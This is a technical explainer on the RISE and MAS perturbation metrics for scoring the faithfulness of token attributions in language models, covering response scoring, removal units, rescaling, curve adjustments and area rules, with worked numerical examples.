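# RISE and MAS: scoring the faithfulness of token attribution in language models by perturbing the input

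## What RISE and MAS measure, and where they come from

RISE and MAS are scores for testing token attributions, which are explanations of a language model's output. A token attribution assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to a chosen output. To compute either score, an evaluator removes tokens from the prompt in the order of those numbers, or restores them to an emptied prompt in the same order, and records the probability of the model's original response at each step. RISE depends only on the order of the numbers, while MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring) also depends on their sizes.

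### Token attribution and faithfulness

The documentation of FlashTrace, a software package that computes token attributions, gives a small example in which the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and then asks what the capital of France is. The response is "Paris". The three prompt tokens with the highest scores are "Paris" (0.184), "capital" (0.131) and "France" (0.119). These figures only illustrate the format, since the token positions beside them do not seem to match the prompt.

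Researchers compute such numbers in several ways. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced FlashTrace, lists methods that remove tokens and measure the change in the output, use gradients (how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly), combine gradients with the model's internal attention weights, or trace relevance through the network's components. These methods often disagree, so they cannot all be accurate. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) cites two earlier studies that found little correlation between attention, gradients and the effect of leaving out one token at a time. It adds that a given method may be no better at finding the important tokens than picking tokens at random.

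The Paris scores would convince most readers because they favor the words a person would probably underline as relevant, but that agreement is not evidence that the model used those words. The training data for Qwen3-8B, the model in the example, almost certainly named the capital of France many times, so the model might well answer "Paris" without the first sentence. If it would, the scores are wrong about which words the answer depended on.

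Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model" (quoted in Madsen et al.), while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. The abstract of *ICE*, an evaluation of seven language models and two attribution methods, reports zero correlation between the two properties (|r| below 0.04). Noise in either measurement could account for some of that, but the result doesn't support using human approval as a proxy for faithfulness. RISE and MAS are meant to measure faithfulness without any human judgment of the explanation.

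### The premise both scores share

There is no record of which tokens a model relied on, so some tests plant the evidence in the prompt. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, tests seven popular attribution methods this way, using a setup modelled on the "needle in a haystack" task, in which a model has to find one relevant passage inside a long text. Pan and colleagues insert sentences giving arbitrary "magic numbers" into long filler text and count how many of the planted tokens land in the top 10% of the attribution. Because the numbers are arbitrary, the model cannot know them from training. But an ordinary prompt contains no planted evidence, and for a mathematics problem or a request for code there is usually no list of correct tokens to compare with.

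RISE and MAS assume that removing what the model relied on should make its original response less probable. For the Paris prompt, an evaluator deletes "Paris", then "capital", then "France", in the order the attribution ranks them, and checks the probability of the answer "Paris" after each deletion. A steep early fall supports the attribution. If the probability hardly changes until the evaluator reaches tokens near the bottom of the ranking, the ranking was poor. The insertion test starts from an emptied prompt and restores tokens, highest-ranked first, so a good ranking should raise the probability of the response early.

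The premise concerns the response the model gave, whether or not it was correct. Pan and colleagues therefore also compute RISE and MAS on a set of responses that they did not filter for correctness, although they need correct answers when they count planted tokens.

In Madsen and colleagues' version of the premise, masking important tokens should hurt the model's performance more than masking *random* tokens does. Nearly any text gets harder to answer from as it loses words, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. Neither RISE nor MAS includes the comparison with random masking, so an evaluator who wants it has to run a random order separately.

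The premise can also fail in both directions. "Capital" and "France" each occur twice in the Paris prompt, so deleting one copy may leave the response unchanged even though the model was using the word, because the other copy carries the same information. Conversely, a deletion can garble a sentence so badly that the response becomes improbable, regardless of what evidence the deleted token carried. A score built on this premise is therefore a proxy for faithfulness, and it can be a poor one for some prompts.

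### From pixel flipping to language models

The procedure comes from work on images. In pixel flipping, an evaluator alters the pixels or small regions of an image, starting with the most relevant, and tracks how the classifier's score for its original answer falls. Samek and colleagues developed this into a general evaluation method in a 2017 paper. Madsen and colleagues credit that paper with the principle behind the erasure metric, their own masking test for text.

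In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the procedure the form that language-model papers now cite. Their deletion test plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, and a small area under the curve indicates a good attribution. Their insertion test adds pixels in order of importance, and a large area is better. They wanted to replace the usual practice at the time, which was to compare an attribution map with boxes that people had drawn around objects. They objected that this could penalise a faithful map. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road underneath it, a faithful map highlights the road and therefore scores worse against the human-drawn box, which records where a person would look.

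Six years later, at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, Walker, Simon and colleagues pointed out in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that these tests use only the ranking of the attribution scores and ignore their magnitudes. Adding 0.5 to every score in the Paris example, for instance, reduces the score of "Paris" from about 1.5 times that of "France" to about 1.1 times. The new scores describe a model that relied on both words almost equally, but their order is unchanged, so RISE deletes the words in the same sequence and gives the same result. Walker and colleagues proved this invariance for the RISE tests and for a related pair of insertion tests. They also proposed a stricter requirement, proportional sensitivity, under which a feature's attribution should be directly proportional to the change that the feature causes in the model's output. MAS adds a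 penalty for departures from this requirement.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the difference with two attribution maps for a picture of a warplane, one visibly noisier than the other. RISE insertion, where higher is better, gave the noisy map 0.992 and the clean one 0.975. MAS reversed the order, giving the noisy map 0.809 and the clean one 0.908. They treat this reversal as the expected result. The example calls for some caution because it relies on the reader agreeing that the cleaner map is better, which is close to a judgment of plausibility. The invariance proof does not rely on that judgment and is the better argument for MAS.

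Proportional sensitivity is also much more demanding than the shared premise, and repeated information makes it hard to satisfy. The effect of deleting a token depends on what else is still in the prompt. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting one may have no effect, and deleting the other may then cause the entire change. Splitting the credit evenly between them seems reasonable, but it will not match the steps of the curve.

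Both scores had been applied to language models by December 2025. Walker and Ewetz, who helped develop MAS, used them in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) as deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, removing whole sentences from the prompt. In February 2026, Pan and colleagues also used the scores only for deletion, but removed tokens in blocks of 5%. By September 2026, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) had reported both deletion and insertion for models that take both images and text.

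Applying RISE and MAS to text rather than images requires choosing which output tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities. An image classifier gives a single probability for a label such as "goldfish", but each token in a written response has its own probability. Pan and colleagues use the joint probability of everything the model wrote, including its intermediate reasoning.

### What the names refer to

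RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) was first the name of an attribution method. The method covers an image with many random masks, records the classifier's probability for the class under each mask, and averages the masks using those probabilities as weights. Pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high receive high importance. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the evaluation tests in the same paper as the method and called them "deletion" and "insertion". Walker and colleagues labelled the tests RISE after the paper, and papers on language models have kept the label. In a table of language-model results, a column headed RISE therefore reports an area under a perturbation curve and does not involve the random-masking method.

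*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the name RISE for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation, an attribution method for language models that is unrelated to the 2018 work. The paper is dated 3 February 2026, one day after the first version of the FlashTrace paper, which uses RISE for the test. The method scores each block of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved document, by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. An evaluator could use the RISE test to score the method's attributions, but the result might be poor on repetitive prompts. The method gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so a deletion test would remove them last even where the response depended on them.

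Walker and colleagues coined the name MAS, short for Magnitude Aligned Scoring. Pan and colleagues expand it the same way, as does *Tracing the Evidence*.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Much of the literature on text uses different terms for closely related measurements. The terms come largely from ERASER, a benchmark DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for explanations of language classifiers. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the probability of the model's prediction when an evaluator removes the tokens the explanation marks as important. *Sufficiency* is the fall when the evaluator keeps those tokens and removes everything else. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the top tenth of the tokens, and 0.8 on the top tenth alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 (higher is better), and sufficiency is 0.1 (lower is better, despite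 the name). Comprehensiveness is therefore the drop at one point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency is the shortfall at one point on an insertion curve, provided the evaluator removes text the same way in both.

AOPC, the *area over the perturbation curve*, averages such drops over a series of steps. Write $p_0$ for the probability with the full prompt and $p_k$ for the probability after step $k$ of $K$. For deletion,

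$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}(p_0 - p_k) = p_0 - \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} p_k .$$

The last term is the average height of the deletion curve. With evenly spaced steps, this is approximately the area under the curve, which RISE reports after rescaling. A high AOPC therefore means the same thing as a low RISE deletion score, and the two should rank attributions almost identically on a single prompt with identical steps. When an explanation consists of continuous scores, ERASER also averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way, over a handful of cut-offs. Cut-offs bunched near the top of the ranking give more weight to the first tokens removed than evenly spaced ones do.

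Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better, so the direction is easy to get wrong. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites Petsiuk and colleagues for its deletion and insertion tests, yet counts a higher area as better for deletion and a lower one as better for insertion. It does so because it plots the probability that the predicted class flips, which rises as evidence is removed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes one of its measures as the area under the probability curve when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and marks higher as better. Read literally, that rewards attributions whose top tokens make little difference. Higher would be better for the area over the curve, so the description may be wrong, but readers would have to check the code before comparing those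 numbers with RISE scores.

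## Choosing the response, its score and the units to remove

Before drawing a curve, an evaluator has to decide which part of the response to score, how to combine its token probabilities into one number, and which pieces of the prompt to remove. Each choice can change the result, yet papers tend to describe them in only a line or two of an appendix. A 2026 paper that proposes an "Attribution Contract" argues that an attribution claim must name its output, its features and its score. Without those details, even a simple claim such as "the second sentence mattered most" is hard to check. It could be true of the final answer but not of the reasoning that led to it. It could also stop being true once the question counts as removable text.

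### Which text to score

A reasoning model usually writes long intermediate reasoning and then a short answer. An evaluator can score the answer, some other span, or the whole output.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which introduced the CAGE method, explains a chosen span of the response. For arithmetic problems, the span is the last sentence, which contains the answer. In another task, the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for a list of three, and the attribution has to explain two of the three. The response in that task appears to be a preset list rather than text the model wrote, so the test concerns what the model would rely on if it had written the list itself.

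*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the reasoning and the answer together, as Pan and colleagues do, but adds the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response. The score therefore also depends on whether the model would still stop at that point. *Tracing the Evidence*, which introduced the VTRACE method, records one response per question, up to 2,048 tokens long, and scores all of it for every method it compares.

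Someone who wants to know why a model answered 42 would naturally score just the answer. Scoring the whole response helps explain why the model wrote everything it did, and much of what models write restates the prompt. A response to a mathematics problem often begins by copying the problem's names and numbers, and these copies become less probable when the originals are removed from the prompt. An attribution can therefore do well on a whole-response test by finding whatever the model copied, including details irrelevant to the answer.

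The attribution should explain the same text that the test scores. Published comparisons don't always do this. The FlashTrace test scores both the reasoning and the answer, but Pan and colleagues had the competing methods explain only the answer. They computed an attribution for each answer token, averaged the results, discarded the share that fell on generated text, and rescaled the rest to sum to one over the prompt. A competing method could correctly find what the answer depended on and still score badly because it missed what the reasoning depended on. FlashTrace also starts from the answer, but it then traces importance back through the reasoning to the prompt.

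It is unclear how much this mismatch matters. When Pan and colleagues restricted FlashTrace to the final token of the response, its RISE deletion score worsened from 0.033 to 0.214 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. This suggests that a narrow target can worsen the score substantially. But switching off the step back through the reasoning made almost no difference on MoreHopQA, a related set with longer chains of inference (0.127 without it, 0.128 with it).

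### Teacher forcing, and facts that leak through the reasoning

Given an altered prompt, a model would probably write a different response. To compare the two texts, the evaluator would need some measure of their similarity, and random variation between generations would blur the effect of the deletion. Teacher forcing avoids both problems. The evaluator feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the *original* response and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that stands there:

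$$p_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}),$$

where $x'$ is the altered prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the original response, $y_{<t}$ is the original text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed parameters. The model generates nothing new, so a single pass scores the entire response.

Scoring only the answer can be misleading because the earlier response tokens, $y_{<t}$, stay fixed during the test and may repeat information deleted from the prompt. Suppose a long prompt includes the sentence "The magic number for lantern is 7421", and the response reads: "The text gives the magic number for lantern as 7421. The answer is 7421." After the evaluator deletes the sentence from the prompt, the first "7421" becomes very improbable because the model has no source for it. The second stays almost certain because the first is still there a few words earlier. An evaluator who scores only the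 answer sees hardly any change and marks down an attribution that correctly ranked the deleted sentence first, even though the model got the number from that sentence.

When the whole response is scored, a fact's drop in probability shows up at its first mention. Later mentions remain probable, so a fact that the reasoning repeats ten times counts about as much as one it states once. Something similar happens within words and stock phrases. If the tokenizer splits "Shakespeare" into two pieces, the second is easy to predict once teacher forcing has supplied the first, so nearly all of the drop occurs at the first piece.

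Pan and colleagues report an experiment that fits this account. They gave Qwen3-8B a problem in which it had to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments, once with written reasoning and once without. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the answer's attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top 10% of the ranking included 26% of the relevant prompt tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% of them when it reasoned first. However, they used a single example, and they measured where attribution methods assigned credit rather than how probable the answer remained after a deletion.

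An evaluator can check for leakage by removing all of the removable text while keeping the response. If the answer is still nearly as probable as before, the model is getting it from the reasoning, and a curve for the answer alone gives little information about the prompt. This matters most for tests like CAGE's arithmetic task, where the explained sentence comes after all the working.

### Combining the token probabilities

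For a response of $L$ tokens, the usual candidates for the response score are the product of the probabilities, the sum of their logarithms, and their geometric mean:

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p_t,\qquad F=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t=\log P,\qquad G=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\right)=P^{1/L}.$$

Each of these scores can be computed from the others, so they all rank altered prompts in the same order by how probable they make a given response. But the size of a fall differs between scores, and the area under a curve depends on that size.

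Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and a deletion lowers the probability of one token, the answer, from 0.9 to 0.001 without changing the probabilities of the other 199. The product of the probabilities falls 900-fold, and the summed log-probability falls by $\log 900 \approx 6.80$. The geometric mean is multiplied by $900^{-1/200} \approx 0.967$, so it falls by only about 3.3%, even though the answer has gone from very likely to very unlikely.

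Evaluators later rescale each curve so that the full prompt scores 1 and the prompt with everything removed scores 0. This can restore the contrast. If only the answer token depends on the prompt, the fall of 3.3% is the whole range of the curve. Rescaling stretches it to a fall from 1 to 0, so all three scores agree.

Usually the rest of the response also depends on the prompt. Suppose that removing everything also cuts the probability of each of the other 199 tokens to about 61% of its former value, a loss of 0.5 in natural-log probability. The same large drop in the answer token's probability then accounts for very different shares of the rescaled range.

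| Response score | Raw change when the answer token collapses | Rescaled fall if only that token depends on the prompt | Rescaled fall if the other tokens do too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 900-fold fall | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Summed log-probability | falls by 6.80 | 1.00 | 0.064 |
| Geometric mean | 3.3% fall | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Rescaling cannot recover the importance of the answer here, because it stretches the curve without giving more weight to the token the evaluator cares about. Many small losses on ordinary connecting words still outweigh one decisive loss. The product has the opposite fault, since the first serious loss takes up nearly the whole range and later ones barely change the curve. Suppose four deletions each make the response ten times less probable, and together they account for the entire fall. For the same model, response and attribution, the rescaled log-probability falls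 in four equal steps and has an area of 0.50 under its curve, while the product loses 90% of its range at the first step and has an area of about 0.15.

The product is also awkward to compute for long responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is below one in a billion for 200 tokens and around $10^{-92}$ for 2,000 tokens, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the geometric mean, which stays between 0 and 1 at any length, so it is convenient when responses vary from a sentence to several pages.

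Liang and colleagues use the summed log-probability both for the test and as the quantity that DeltaTrace divides among the prompt tokens. Using the same quantity for both is sensible, but it gives DeltaTrace an advantage over methods designed to explain something else. Pan and colleagues describe their score as a joint probability, which is the product of the token probabilities, but Liang and colleagues describe the deletion test released with FlashTrace as a sum of log-probabilities. The published numbers fit a sum better. FlashTrace averages a RISE deletion score of about 0.35 on mathematics problems, whereas with a product, the curve for a long response would normally drop sharply within the first few steps and the score would be much closer to zero.

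*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* says only that its test measures "output probability". It gives no formula, so this could be the probability of the explained span or of the whole response, calculated in any of the three ways. The Attribution Contract is meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

An evaluator interested in one particular fact can more simply score only the span where the response first states it. This avoids most of the leakage, because the response contains no earlier copy of the fact, and most of the dilution, because the span is short. However, someone has to find the span, and in a long derivation the first statement of the fact may be a paraphrase.

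### Which units to remove, and which to leave alone

The smallest unit that can be removed is the token. Most attribution methods score individual tokens, but tokens are often fragments of words, and a fragment left behind can be enough for the model to guess the rest. Removing whole words avoids this. Removing whole sentences leaves the remaining text more natural and takes fewer steps, but it gives less detail, because a sentence with one decisive name and thirty unimportant words is treated as a single unit.

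Most tests on long prompts group tokens, even when the ranking is by token, because each step requires another pass through the model. For the 1,024-token prompts in Pan and colleagues' retrieval tests, each 5% block has about 51 tokens, and their order within the block doesn't affect the score. VTRACE's test also uses at most 20 groups. In CAGE's sentence-level test, a prompt with nine claims and an instruction gives a curve of roughly ten steps.

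The evaluator must also decide which positions are *eligible* for removal. Besides a passage of evidence, a prompt to a chat model contains a question, often some formatting instructions, and the chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Removing the template would probably disrupt almost any response without showing what evidence the model used, and *Tracing the Evidence* leaves it in place, along with a system instruction telling the model to end with a line beginning "Final answer:". If that instruction were eligible, removing it would make those words in the fixed response less probable, and an attribution would gain credit for finding a formatting rule.

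The question is a harder case, because models do depend on it. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a passage names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them the question is about. An attribution that gives this phrase no weight misses something the answer depends on, and a test that only removes text from the passage cannot detect the omission. But if the question can also be removed, an attribution can get a steep early fall just by ranking the question first, and the curve is then less informative about which part of the passage mattered. CAGE's sentence-level attributions on MoreHopQA include the question. DeltaTrace allows either context or question tokens as sources and holds all other prompt tokens fixed, following the eligible positions released with the FlashTrace data.

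*Tracing the Evidence* runs the test once with only image regions eligible for removal and once with question tokens eligible too. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VTRACE's RISE deletion score is 0.352 with the image alone and 0.180 with both. VTRACE ranks the image regions in the same order in both settings, so the lower score does not mean it ranks them better. Adding the question changes both what the test can remove and the fully emptied prompt that defines zero on the rescaled curve. Reporting both settings seems best where resources allow.

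### Turning token scores into sentence scores

When the test removes sentences but the attribution method scores tokens, the evaluator has to combine the token scores. Adding them favors long sentences. A sentence of 40 tokens scoring 0.01 each totals 0.40, while one of 8 tokens scoring 0.03 each totals 0.24. The evaluator removes the long sentence first, even though each token in the short one scored three times as high. Removing the long sentence also deletes more text, so if the horizontal axis counts sentences, the curve may fall steeply for that reason alone. Adding token scores to get word scores has a milder version of the same effect, since a rare surname split into four tokens has four scores added together.

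A long sentence's advantage is sometimes legitimate. DeltaTrace builds its token scores to add up to a measured change in log-probability, so the sum for a sentence is that sentence's share of the change. A long sentence may have a larger share because it contains more of what the model used. This reasoning requires the sum to include negative scores, which mark tokens that made the response less probable. If 40 irrelevant tokens have scores that alternate between +0.01 and −0.01, their sum is zero, but the positive scores alone sum to 0.20, and that total grows with length.

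Liang and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of their positive token scores when they test whether DeltaTrace recovers the known evidence for HotpotQA questions. They limit the selected sentences to 30% of the passage's tokens, which offsets some of the bias toward long sentences because those reach the limit faster. Their deletion test ranks individual tokens, so this bias does not affect its RISE and MAS scores.

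Averaging stops long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens, but it can also rank an important long sentence too low. If a 40-token sentence has one decisive name scoring 0.30 and its other tokens score zero, its average is 0.0075, below that of a short sentence whose tokens all score 0.01. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages token scores for its gradient-based methods. For perturbation methods, it removes each whole sentence and measures the effect, which gives a total for the sentence rather than an average per token. Differences between gradient and perturbation methods in that evaluation could therefore come partly from how they handle sentence length.

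Sentence scores can also be converted to token scores. To save time on long prompts, Pan and colleagues computed scores for three of the competing methods by sentence and copied each score to every token in the sentence, which they say typically cut the running time by a factor of 20 to 50. The token-level test then cannot rank the tokens within a sentence, and a 5% block may end partway through a sentence. Copying also favors long sentences again when a metric uses the sizes of the scores, as MAS does. A 30-token sentence with a score of 0.2 receives a total of 6, while a 10-token sentence with a score of 0.3 receives 3, so the lower-scoring sentence gets twice as much of the attribution.

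## Computing the RISE deletion and insertion scores

Once an evaluator has fixed the response, the response score and the removable units, computing a RISE score takes a ranking of those units, a series of model runs and some arithmetic. Published procedures are broadly the same but differ in the last steps, which adjust the curve and measure its area. On a short prompt, these differences can change the score more than switching attribution methods.

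### The procedure

For the deletion score, the evaluator does the following:

1. Rank the removable units by attribution, highest first. If there are too many to remove singly, cut the ranking into $N$ blocks of about equal size.
2. Score the fixed response under the full prompt by teacher forcing, and call the result $f_0$.
3. Remove the top block and score the response again to get $f_1$. Then remove the next block as well, leaving the first one out, and continue until no removable text remains. The last score is $f_N$.
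4. Rescale the scores so that the curve starts at 1 and ends at 0:

$$\bar f_k=\frac{f_k-f_N}{f_0-f_N}.$$

5. Plot $\bar f_k$ against the fraction of blocks removed, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and take the area underneath (the trapezoidal rule):

$$\text{RISE}_{\text{del}}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\bar f_0+\bar f_N}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\bar f_k\right).$$

For the deletion score, a lower area under the curve is better. To compute the insertion score, the evaluator starts from the emptied prompt and restores the same blocks, highest-ranked first. The rescaled curve then rises from 0 to 1, and a higher area is better.

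One curve takes $N+1$ model runs. The deletion and insertion curves together take $2N$ if the evaluator empties the prompt the same way for both, because they then share the runs on the full and emptied prompts. *Tracing the Evidence* limits the number of groups to 20, so a curve needs at most 21 runs, whereas removing the tokens of a 1,024-token prompt one at a time would take 1,025. The runs on the full and emptied prompts don't depend on the ranking, so different attribution methods can share them too. Testing eight methods on one prompt with 20 groups therefore takes 154 runs for deletion instead of 168.

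### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four removable sentences, and an attribution ranks them A, B, C, D. The response score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.80 with the full prompt and 0.30 with all four sentences removed, so we rescale scores by subtracting 0.30 and dividing by 0.50.

| Sentences present | Response score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.800 | 1 |
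| B, C, D | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| C, D | 0.350 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| none | 0.300 | 0 |
| A | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.725 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C | 0.775 | 0.95 |

Deleting in the order A, B, C, D gives the curve 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0. Its area is $\tfrac14(0.5+0.4+0.1+0.05)=0.2625$. An attribution with the opposite ranking gives the curve 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.6, 0, with an area of 0.725.

These numbers have a simple interpretation. Write $d_k=\bar f_{k-1}-\bar f_k$ for the fall at step $k$. The falls add up to 1, and the area formula rearranges to

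$$\text{RISE}_{\text{del}}=\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k\,\frac{k-\tfrac12}{N}.$$

The deletion score is therefore the average point at which the response loses its probability, measured as a fraction of the prompt removed. With A first, that point comes when about a quarter of the prompt is gone. Deleting A lowers the probability by 0.6 in both orders, and moving that drop from the first step to the last adds $0.6\times0.75=0.45$ to the score, which is nearly all of the difference between 0.2625 and 0.725. The score depends mostly on whether the decisive units come first, and the order of the minor ones hardly matters.

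### When rescaling goes wrong

Petsiuk and colleagues took the area under the probability curve without rescaling it. In the example, the raw deletion area is about 0.43, of which 0.30 is the response's probability with every sentence deleted. Rescaling removes this floor, which varies between prompts and does not depend on the attribution.

Rescaling divides by $f_0-f_N$, the gap between the response's scores with the full and the emptied prompt, so when that gap is small, minor fluctuations in the score can dominate the curve. Suppose the model scores the response at 0.52 with the full prompt and 0.50 with the emptied prompt. A partly emptied prompt that scores 0.56 then gets a rescaled value of 3, and one that scores 0.45 gets −2.5. If the emptied prompt scores higher than the full one, the denominator is negative and the curve flips, so a fall in the response score appears as a rise.

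Prompts with a small gap are common enough to need a rule. The gap is small whenever the model knows the answer from training or the fixed reasoning leaks the evidence. Averaging over prompts also weights each rescaled curve equally, so a prompt with a gap of 0.02 affects the final score as much as one with a gap of 0.9.

In their paper on *FRInGe*, an attribution method for image classifiers, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) keep the denominator at or above a small positive constant and then clip the curve to the range from 0 to 1. This prevents division by zero, but it can give a perfect deletion score when blurring the image made the prediction more probable. If the blurred reference image scores higher than every other image on the curve, subtracting its score makes all the other values negative. Clipping turns them into 0, so the deletion area is 0.

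For their MAS scores, Martino and Tschiatschek instead exclude any image whose gap is one millionth or less. The exclusion depends on the image, the classifier and the reference, but not on the attribution, so every method is scored on the same images. But the threshold is so low that it prevents little more than division by zero. With a gap of 0.001, a random change of 0.0005 still moves the curve by half its height. The formula in *Tracing the Evidence* has no minimum gap. A better rule would set a meaningful minimum before the test and report how many prompts fall below it, since for those prompts the test shows only that the response didn't depend on the removable text.

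### What clipping and forced monotonicity hide

In practice, a deletion curve can rise at some steps. *Tracing the Evidence* removes these rises by replacing each point with the lowest value so far. On the insertion curve, it replaces each point with the highest value so far. It then clips the values on both curves to between 0 and 1. Martino and Tschiatschek do the same for MAS, but for their ordinary insertion and deletion areas they only clip the values.

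A deletion curve might have the readings 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0. Here the third removal raised the response score from 0.3 to 0.8, perhaps because the third sentence contradicted the response, or because the second removal left a garbled text that itself lowered the probability. The running minimum changes the readings to 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and lowers the area from 0.625 to 0.5. This improves the attribution's score whichever explanation is right, and the reader can no longer see the rise.

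This adjustment can only lower a deletion area and only raise an insertion area, so it can make any attribution look more faithful than it is, with the largest effect on those with the bumpiest curves. In a deletion curve, a single unusually low reading early on pulls down every later point above it. If that reading is below 0, meaning that a partial prompt supports the response less than no prompt does, clipping sets it to 0 and the running minimum keeps the rest of the curve at 0.

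The adjustment can be justified when individual scores are noisy, but scoring the same text repeatedly under teacher forcing gives nearly identical numbers, so the bumps in a language model's curve mostly reflect real effects of the altered text. It seems better to report the unadjusted area as well, or at least to count how often the curve reversed direction.

### Insertion is deletion in the opposite order

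Inserting the four sentences in the order A, B, C, D gives 0, 0.6, 0.85, 0.95, 1. The area is 0.725, exactly the area for deleting them in the order D, C, B, A. This is no coincidence. After $k$ insertions, the prompt contains the $k$ highest-ranked units. An evaluator who instead starts from the full prompt and deletes the lowest-ranked units first has the same $k$ units left after $N-k$ deletions. If the replacement for missing text is the same, the two prompts are identical, and so are their response scores:

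$$f^{\text{ins, descending}}_k=f^{\text{del, ascending}}_{N-k}.$$

One curve is the other read from right to left, so their areas are equal. The proof also requires that the blocks have the same boundaries in both directions and that any tied units reverse their order.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note this identity for image classifiers, provided the evaluator removes every pixel. In their own experiments they mask at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the images reasonably natural. With that limit, restoring the top 15% to a blank image is quite a different test from deleting the bottom 15% from a full one.

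Other common choices also break the identity. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value but began insertion from a blurred image, so their two tests never score the same inputs at intermediate steps. Forcing the curves to be monotonic is a less obvious cause. Read from right to left, the bumpy curve above becomes an insertion curve with values 0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 1 and the same area, 0.625. Taking the running maximum changes the values to 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and raises the area to 0.75, while the running minimum lowered the deletion curve's area to 0.5.

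### Necessity and sufficiency

Deletion and insertion score different prompts even when they use the same order. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked units are necessary, meaning that the response becomes improbable without them. Petsiuk and colleagues described this as removing the "cause" of the decision. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked units are sufficient, meaning that they make the response probable on their own. In the example, A is fairly necessary, since removing it takes away 60% of the range, and fairly sufficient, since inserting it alone restores 60%.

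If the units' contributions were additive, the second test would add no information. The rest of the units would contribute whatever the top units did not, so the two curves would sum to 1 at every step, as would the two areas. The areas for the four sentences come close, with $0.2625+0.725=0.9875$. A sum well below 1 suggests that units support the response only in combination, because neither the top units nor the rest are enough alone. A sum above 1 suggests that units duplicate one another.

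The figures for VTRACE in *Tracing the Evidence* fit this reading. On MMStar, its insertion areas and the deletion areas given earlier sum to about 0.95 when only image regions can be removed (0.600 + 0.352) and about 0.76 when question tokens can be removed too (0.581 + 0.180). Neither the image nor the question is much use for predicting the answer without the other. The sums are only rough indications, because the forced monotonicity in these figures moves the two areas in opposite directions.

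The two curves still use only eight of the 16 possible subsets of the four sentences. For instance, the response score with only B and D present does not affect either area.

### How the area rule changes the score

The trapezoidal rule gives the first and last points half weight. Summing all five points of the A-first deletion curve at full weight and dividing by the four steps gives 0.3875 instead of 0.2625 from the same model runs. Two other simple averages give two more values.

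| Area rule | Deletion, A first | Deletion, D first | Insertion, A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoids | 0.2625 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Sum of all five points, divided by 4 | 0.3875 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Mean of all five points | 0.3100 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Mean without the starting point | 0.1375 | 0.600 | 0.850 |

Gevaert and colleagues define their scores by the rule in the last row, but the identity they state does not hold exactly under that rule. Deletion omits the value of the full prompt, which is 1, while insertion omits the value of the emptied prompt, which is 0. The two results therefore differ by $1/N$, which is 0.25 here but would be negligible for an image with thousands of pixels.

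For a rescaled curve, the first two rows always differ by $1/(2N)$, which is 0.125 with four sentences and 0.025 with 20 blocks. This offset is the same for every attribution on a given prompt, so it cannot change which one scores best. It does affect comparisons between papers and averages over prompts with different numbers of sentences. Under the trapezoidal rule, the score cannot reach 0 even if deleting the top-ranked sentence reduces the curve to 0 immediately. With four sentences, that curve is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and its area is 0.125.

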